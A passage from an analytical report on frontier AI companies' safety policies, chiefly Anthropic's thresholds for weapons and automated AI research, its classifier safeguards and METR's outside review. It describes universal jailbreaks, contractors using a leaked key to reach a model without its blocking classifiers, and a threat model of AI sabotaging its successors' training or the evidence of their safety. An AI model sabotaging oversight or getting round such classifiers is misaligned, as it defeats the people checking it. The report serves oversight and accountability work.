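The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies more broadly, on what they have done as well as what they have written. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Five of the companies also completed a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

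One of the index's six areas is safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's four dimensions for this area and used some of its evidence, but left the grading to its own panel. Both assessments rank Anthropic first and criticise unclear thresholds and weak independent oversight. However, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic about a third of the available marks, while the panel gave it a B−. Anthropic revised its policy between the two assessments, which may explain part of the difference, but the panel criticised the main change, so the revision is unlikely to have raised the grade. More likely, the panel used a less demanding standard than the one SaferAI took from aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders cannot check this, because the index has no fixed weights for its indicators and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. SaferAI's published reasoning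 is the better guide to what the frameworks contained in late 2025.

They also differ on what would make a threshold clear. The institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds with measurable conditions, but accept that these can be qualitative. xAI's framework supports their view. Its thresholds are already numerical, yet the panel considered them "effectively non-binding" because xAI has no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. xAI received a D for its framework, only slightly better than the D− that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received without one. The panel gave those two some credit for their dedicated safety teams, whereas Stelling and colleagues left out companies with no framework.

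Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of the panel share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, since the businesses using such models can add the safety controls they need. These are reasons to be cautious about the letter grades, but they do not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

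The index also covers a change that came too late for SaferAI's study. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. All four had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below their thresholds, with no exception for competition. They can cite the clause that lets their approaches evolve, but it also requires them to explain each change publicly, so it does not allow the unexplained weakening that Stelling and colleagues had already found in some frameworks.

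## Anthropic's weapons threshold and the safeguards tied to it

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that its newest model was too weak to need them. The underlying promise dates from September 2023, in the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic rewrote the threshold, the tests and the security standard between those dates, and has rewritten parts of them since. It keeps old versions of the policy online, so outsiders can compare its promises over time.

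### The safety levels of 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. The company placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at that level might give a user some information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of practical use. ASL-3 applied if access to a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if the model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

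The levels worked as if-then commitments. Once a model showed ASL-3 abilities, Anthropic would not train it further until the security measures for that level were in place. It would not let anyone use the model, including its own staff, until the deployment measures were also ready. Anthropic also promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic measured the added risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It explicitly excluded other companies' language models from this baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which a company could justify releasing a dangerous model because another company already had.

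Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, describes the person the model would be helping, which the 2023 wording did not. Under this version, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. This is close to Carnegie's example of a novice, but Carnegie suggested a 10 percent chance of success, while Anthropic put no number on "significantly".

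### From fixed tests to a burden of proof

The first policy relied on tests meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic would run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without better training methods. It would also run them every three months to catch gains from better prompting or tools.

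The tests were meant to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of being dangerous. If a model just missed the warning level, the company would test it again after its effective compute had grown by a factor of four, and so catch it in time. The policy also set how hard testers had to try. A model counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring out the dangerous ability by spending up to 1 percent of the training cost on techniques such as further training.

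Little of this has survived, as the table shows.

| Rule | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Results of tests specified in advance | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Anthropic's analysis in a Risk Report |
| Timing | Every 4× in effective compute and every three months | Every 4×, or after six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
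| Safety margin | 6× | An informal forecast of further progress | None specified |
| Elicitation | Up to 1 percent of training cost | Match what a realistic attacker could do | "Significant effort", with no set method |
| If the evidence is unclear | Pause and find out whether the test was too cautious | Act as though the model has crossed the threshold | No set rule |

Anthropic explained its 2024 changes by saying that tests written in advance could miss a new danger or raise false alarms, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It said it dropped the three-month schedule because the schedule led to rushed testing, and the sixfold margin because there was no reliable way to set one.

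The October 2024 change in the last row made the policy stricter, although the first four rows look like a steady loosening. Under the fixed tests, a model that did not trigger the alarm could stay at ASL-2. Under the new rule, Anthropic had to show that the model was safe at that level, and any failure to show it counted as crossing the threshold, so doubt worked against the company. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough, which left a lot to judgement.

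With the new version, Anthropic published a list of the ways in which it had fallen short of the old one during its first year:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days late. The delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation.
- It replaced the sample tasks for testing autonomy with better ones, without first updating the policy, as one reading of the text required.
- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
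- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that each lapse had added minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them. The first two lapses are trivial. The third is more serious than it sounds, because weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic responded by tracking such omissions systematically, but it relaxed the rules on late tests and the missing margin. Outsiders could not have discovered most of these lapses, so Anthropic deserves credit for listing them. This also raises the question of whether companies that have published no such list have had lapses of their own.

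### What the threshold triggers

Anthropic described its plans for the deployment and security standards of ASL-3 in October 2024.

The main deployment safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read a user's request and the answer as the main model writes it, and can cut the answer off. In slower monitoring afterwards, a lightweight model scans past conversations and a stronger one examines whatever looks suspicious. When the company learns of a jailbreak, it retrains the classifiers to recognise it. Vetted users with a legitimate need, such as some safety testers, can get access without the usual blocking.

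Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. An attacker would learn little from a single failed refusal but could use a universal jailbreak to get advice for a whole project. The company therefore runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding universal jailbreaks, and it looks for signs that people are trading them.

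Anthropic also changed the test these defences had to pass. In 2023 it expected world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic and fail to get information that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse. In 2024 it dropped the minimum hours and instead had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get such information "consistently". The information also counted only if it "greatly" increased their abilities compared with other available tools. An occasional success by a red team would have counted against the first standard but not necessarily the second.

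Anthropic's security plans included giving employees only temporary access to model weights, with a colleague's approval, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. The company expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its staff for security work. The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It does not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

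These protections remained in place after the 2026 rewrite of the policy, which withdrew much else. GovAI lists them among the commitments that Anthropic still makes regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving them, with classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. The threshold has narrowed to cover only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

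The American broadcaster WDBO (2026) reported that Anthropic, reviewing misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, had found unnamed people trying to get Claude's help with work that might have led to a biological weapon.

### The activation of May 2025

Anthropic began building the ASL-3 safeguards before any model required them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but the company expected that another model might soon. It released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards on 22 May 2025.

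Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3 because test scores had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. It called the move precautionary and provisional, and did not announce that the model had crossed the threshold. A reader who commented on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article about the release, wondered how this differed from reaching ASL-3. The 2024 rule required the same safeguards in both cases. Anthropic had warned in a footnote of a possibly long period in which a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company could not rule out the risk.

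This is fairly strong evidence that an if-then commitment can influence a company. Anthropic had the safeguards ready and applied them to a commercial product, even though they made it somewhat worse for legitimate users. Anthropic also says the ASL-3 standard led it to develop better classifiers. The activation was much less useful for persuading anyone else, because "we cannot rule it out" is less convincing to a government or a rival than "we have measured it".

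The article's main complaint was that Anthropic's policy in May 2025 still did not define ASL-4, although the company had promised in 2023 to define its ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. Defenders of the company replied that it had set higher thresholds and tested Opus 4 against them. For weapons, the higher threshold was the ability to substantially help the development programmes of moderately resourced states.

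Both sides are partly right, because Anthropic had withdrawn the original promise in March 2025. In the current policy's changelog, the company explains that abilities do not fall naturally into numbered levels, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its web page of policy updates, Anthropic lists only the new commitment for that month and omits the one it replaced, so someone relying on that page would have believed the 2023 promise still stood.

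### The exclusion of insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard. The 2024 version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all insiders who were either "sophisticated" or compromised by a state.

A "sophisticated" insider here means anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with no espionage skills therefore counts as one if her job lets her request access. Among employees, the safeguards still cover only those who neither have this access nor can request it, and they would find it hardest to steal anything.

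Anthropic called this a minor revision. It explained in the changelog that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause that. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so these employees do not change the overall risk much. At its higher threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft.

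The argument is reasonable if a thief would keep the weights or sell them to one buyer, but weaker if an employee might publish them. Everyone would then have access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not patch this as it can patch a jailbreak. The company could still be right that such a theft is very unlikely, but it did not publish details that would help outsiders judge, such as how many employees can request access or exactly which systems "process model weights".

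The other objection was to the timing. Lowering a standard a week before having to meet it gives people reason to suspect that the company would otherwise have failed. Anthropic followed its procedure as written by publicly recording the change before the release, but the procedure did not require the company to wait or to show that it could have met the old standard.

A related dispute concerns the cloud companies whose computers run Claude. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the standard commits Anthropic to protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Whether the commitment covers them depends on who counts as an insider. If insiders include a cloud provider's staff, the May 2025 footnote excludes many of them from the attackers covered. Most readers would take "insiders" to mean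 Anthropic's own employees, and in that case the company has promised to resist attackers who control the buildings its models run in.

### A trial with 153 novices

The 2023 policy mentioned measuring a model's help with weapons directly, by taking people with roughly the skills of a real attacker, giving only some of them the model, and comparing the two groups' success. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a large, preregistered experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, just after the release of Opus 4, they randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. The tasks together represented the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic material.

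AI made no significant difference to the main result. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (five people) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

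The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. High scores on written biology tests had suggested that they might, so the trial also shows how much such tests can overstate practical help. These models did not meet Carnegie's 10 percent standard.

The trial does not show that Anthropic was wrong to activate ASL-3. So few people finished the core tasks that even if AI had doubled the number from five to ten, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant. The upper end of the pooled estimate, 2.62, would count as significant help by most standards, so the company could not have used this trial to rule out that its model had reached the threshold. The participants also had only one summer, while Anthropic's threshold includes people with science degrees who might work for much longer.

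The result is also getting old, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and the trial cannot show how much current ones would help the same people. A trial takes months to run and months more to publish, while companies release new models every few weeks or months. Anthropic has not waited for such evidence. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons.

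### Eleven months without classifiers

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that its most important safeguard, the blocking classifiers, had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help train it. The gap lasted from the day the safeguard was activated in May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the disclosure. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

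A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of suspicious conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no way to screen out even relatively unskilled attackers. The 2024 policy allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users, provided that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent protection. This arrangement seems unlikely to have met that condition.

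Anthropic then had another of its models search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap caused harm, but after discovering it, the company thinks other, similar failures are more likely than it had thought. It retroactively raised its risk estimate for February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

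In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic closed the gap the same day it learned of it from an outside tip.

These failures suggest that a safeguard's coverage matters as much as its strength. Red teams can spend months attacking a classifier without noticing that some traffic never passes through it. The disclosure also shows the value of Risk Reports, since no outsider could have found the problem from the policy or the public product.

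Anthropic also published a goal for its red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, and it met that goal in October 2026. The significance of this depends on how skilled those participants are. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Anthropic's red team could therefore outperform the bounty participants and still miss jailbreaks that the institute finds.

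### The threshold for novel weapons

The threshold that triggered ASL-3 concerns weapons that already exist. Anthropic has a higher threshold for new weapons, which could be worse than anything in nature and which nobody would have prepared for. The Next Web reports that this higher threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups develop such weapons. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

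The new definition is much more specific. It concerns a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets the team design and deploy a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023, so progress by rivals does not change it.

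Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about. This reason has some merit, because almost any good research tool "significantly helps" a biologist, so models that changed little about who could build a weapon were likely to meet the old threshold. But the change also affected the result in August 2026, when the company reported that its models might give significant help to the relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to avoid concluding that the models might have crossed it.

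Mowshowitz thinks it reasonable to treat expertise no longer being a barrier as the main scenario, but worries about a rule that ignores every other way in which AI could help. He also objects to the pattern of developers moving their thresholds, which he now expects any leading developer to do when its model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless. In his view, companies should sometimes honour a threshold even when they think it "should not count", because deciding in advance is meant to guard against rationalisation under pressure. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, and thinks Anthropic's release decisions have so far been good.

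If one of its models crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threats the threshold covers. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, with security at roughly RAND's SL4, but it does not commit to following them unilaterally. The rewording therefore affected what the company had to admit about its models more than what it had to build. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already put very strict biology classifiers on its Mythos 5 model.

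Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. The overall range he cites, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher at both ends, as it would be with about ten such groups. He thinks the estimates are too low, especially for accidental release, and argues that even a risk of 1 in 50 per decade would make prevention extremely important.

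In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in his review of the release, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The sixfold margin of 2023 was meant to provide that warning, and Anthropic has not found a replacement.

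## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Besides its weapons thresholds, Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI R&D, which could produce dangerous abilities faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic has defined this threshold in six ways since 2023. In a system card dated 9 November 2026, it judged that its newest model did not meet the latest definition. On 10 November, it told prospective investors that it had met that definition.

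### Six definitions in three years

Anthropic explains most of the changes in the changelog of its current policy, version 3.4.

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold | Anthropic's reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help | A provisional threshold, while the company developed a better sense of the threats |
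| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development. Self-replication becomes a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation | Self-replication at the level first considered did not call for ASL-3, while faster AI development could outpace safety work |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or it can dramatically speed up the rate of effective scaling | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
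| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | A "working" definition, adopted in a complete rewrite of the policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | Readers could take the February wording to mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity |
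| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much | AI that merely offsets a slowdown should not count |

The 2024 change moved the focus from a model that escapes the company's control to one that does useful work inside the company. A model could speed up research enormously without copying itself, so the new threshold fits the danger better. Anthropic also hoped the threshold would give early warning of AI that could automate research in other fields.

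The March 2025 split let Anthropic attach different safeguards to different abilities. At the lower threshold, matching an entry-level researcher, it promised ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. At the higher threshold, it promised at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the model's weights against states.

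### Why Anthropic wrote sabotage reports early

At first, Anthropic could easily show that a model was below both thresholds by testing whether it could handle a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If the model failed, the company considered both thresholds ruled out, because a model that cannot do a day's programming is very unlikely to replace a researcher. A pass was much weaker evidence, because a junior researcher works on projects that last for months, and a model might do well on short tasks without being able to do that job. Once models passed, Anthropic had to assess directly whether they had reached the thresholds.

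In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given a similar warning in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

A LessWrong post by wunan discusses an example of this kind of evidence, a Claude system card in which all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, meaning that models scored near the maximum and the tests could barely distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The card also included heavy users' estimates of how much the model increased their output. The median was a doubling, and the mean was more than a tripling. One commenter did not believe these figures, because METR had earlier found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their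 own work. If the tests are saturated and the staff's estimates are unreliable, the company has to rely mostly on its own judgement.

Under the burden of proof Anthropic adopted in 2024, if it could not rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold, it would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and the affirmative case. Anthropic maintained that neither model had crossed the threshold, so it did not have to make the affirmative case. The sabotage risk reports it promised when it launched Opus 4.5 nevertheless cover much of the same material.

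Sabotage here means action by a model, intended or not, that is hard to undo and makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks that in the near term this could happen mainly inside AI companies. A model that helps with research might manipulate the training of its successors, or tamper with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

Anthropic had already piloted such a report for Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR read the pilot report without redactions, as it did the Opus 4.6 report, which it reviewed in March (METR, 2026).

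This was a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold. A premature report takes some staff time, but a late one could mean the company uses a dangerous model internally before anyone has examined the risk. Anthropic could take the precaution without first settling whether Opus 4.6 was as good as a junior researcher.

Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic removed the junior-researcher threshold from its policy. Version 3.0 kept the work on sabotage and moved it into its own category, which the company covers in its Risk Reports. But Anthropic no longer had to determine whether a model could do an entry-level research job, just as it was becoming hard to defend the answer that none could. The remaining threshold, two years of progress in one year, was far higher. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds that were easier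 to measure, and it repeated this in April and July without adding any.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with the new policy, arguing that the risk of catastrophe from a model like Opus 4.6 automating research was low. METR (2026) published an outside review of this argument in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

### The two current tests

Anthropic can now reach the threshold in either of two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is much harder to meet than the 2025 standard of a junior researcher, because the models would have to choose the company's research directions as well as carry out the work.

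The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity.
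- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic explains "twice the rate" with an example in which a company normally triples the computing power it uses each year, and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective. Together these give a yearly "effective scale-up" of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the company makes two normal years of progress in one, so the scale-up is 9 × 9 = 81. At *r* times the normal rate, the yearly scale-up is 9 to the power of *r*.

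The example also shows why doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grew as before, algorithms would improve ninefold in a year, and the total scale-up would be 3 × 9 = 27. This is only 1.5 times the normal pace, because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5. To reach 81, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three times their normal pace.

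Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, takes this reasoning further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She estimates that algorithmic progress must run roughly two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Labour must increase by more than that, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not directly give them more of it. In a simple economic model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour. Her rough guess is that by late 2026 Anthropic would need AI to make its researchers ten times as productive, though she stresses that the true figure could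 be much higher or lower. If she is broadly right, a company's researchers could be working several times faster while the company is still well below the threshold.

The July revision made the second test harder to meet. It added a comparison with past rates of progress, whereas the April version compared progress only with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Suppose discoveries were getting harder, so that progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI kept it at the old pace. Under the April version, that would have counted as a doubling. Anthropic decided that it should not count, because the slowdown might go on cancelling AI's contribution and keep progress steady. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the building of still better AI. It also changed the last condition,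 from a trend that "could lead" to greater acceleration to one that "seems likely" to.

The argument is reasonable if the main danger is a runaway process. But a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without reaching the threshold. People might then understand less and less of how its models are made, even if those models improved no faster than before.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

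Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, five weeks after the July revision. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The revision therefore probably did not decide the result, since the company believed it fell short of the threshold even on the comparison it had used in April.

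Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but it was noticeably less confident because its best tests based on individual tasks had saturated. It relied instead on "leading indicators", signs of faster progress that appear before finished models do. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that these indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

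The private version of the report was less reassuring, with Anthropic's central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

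If that indicator measures the same kind of progress as the policy, a factor of 1.97 turns the normal 9× scale-up into about 76×, compared with 81× at the threshold. No company can measure its progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. The indicator may also track something narrower than overall capabilities, in which case it could not settle whether progress had reached the threshold. "Less than a factor of 2" is accurate for 1.97, but it would be equally accurate for 1.2, which is far from the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

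In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July, the last date the report covered, was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

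### What METR found inside the company

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

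Anthropic gave METR a great deal of internal data. METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

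METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table shows how far METR's estimates vary. The last column converts each pace into a yearly scale-up, using the 9× baseline from Anthropic's example and assuming the index tracks the same kind of progress.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Equivalent yearly scale-up |
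|---|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times | 65× |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 27× to 470× |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 11× to 585× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times | 22× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | 81×; 17× or 729× |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR got the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

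METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The benchmarks may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making the later improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would mean that part of the acceleration never happened.

METR's overall judgement of about 2 also rests on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on its team agreed with the figure. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well such findings carry over to more complex work. Choosing which experiment to run next is an example of such work, and a company cannot automate its research without automating that choice.

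### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it was very unsure of this figure, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on one either.

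One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Employees also answered informal Slack polls with emoji, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The average is close to Cotra's guess of ten, but both numbers are so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence.

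Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but METR's central figures do not quite establish this. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than the doubling Anthropic's policy requires. If the pace instead rose to 3, with AI still causing 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.4. AI would then have more than doubled the pace, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold. Both cases are within the range METR considered plausible.

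METR's baseline may also differ from the policy's. METR measured the acceleration against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had an earlier and faster period, doubling the more recent rate would not be enough to meet the threshold.

The evidence is stronger for the last condition, that the acceleration seems likely to grow. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

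### What Anthropic redacted

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered to its findings. METR stated its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

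Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the risk that the threshold addresses. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same methods are valuable trade secrets. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would add to the risk and how much is commercially valuable. They have to trust METR "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. There is some reason to trust METR, which took no payment and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August report. Still, nobody outside the two organisations can check whether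 another evaluator would have read the same evidence differently.

### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its prospectus, the document that a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. A prospectus has to warn investors about important risks. Zinner compared three versions of one of these warnings:

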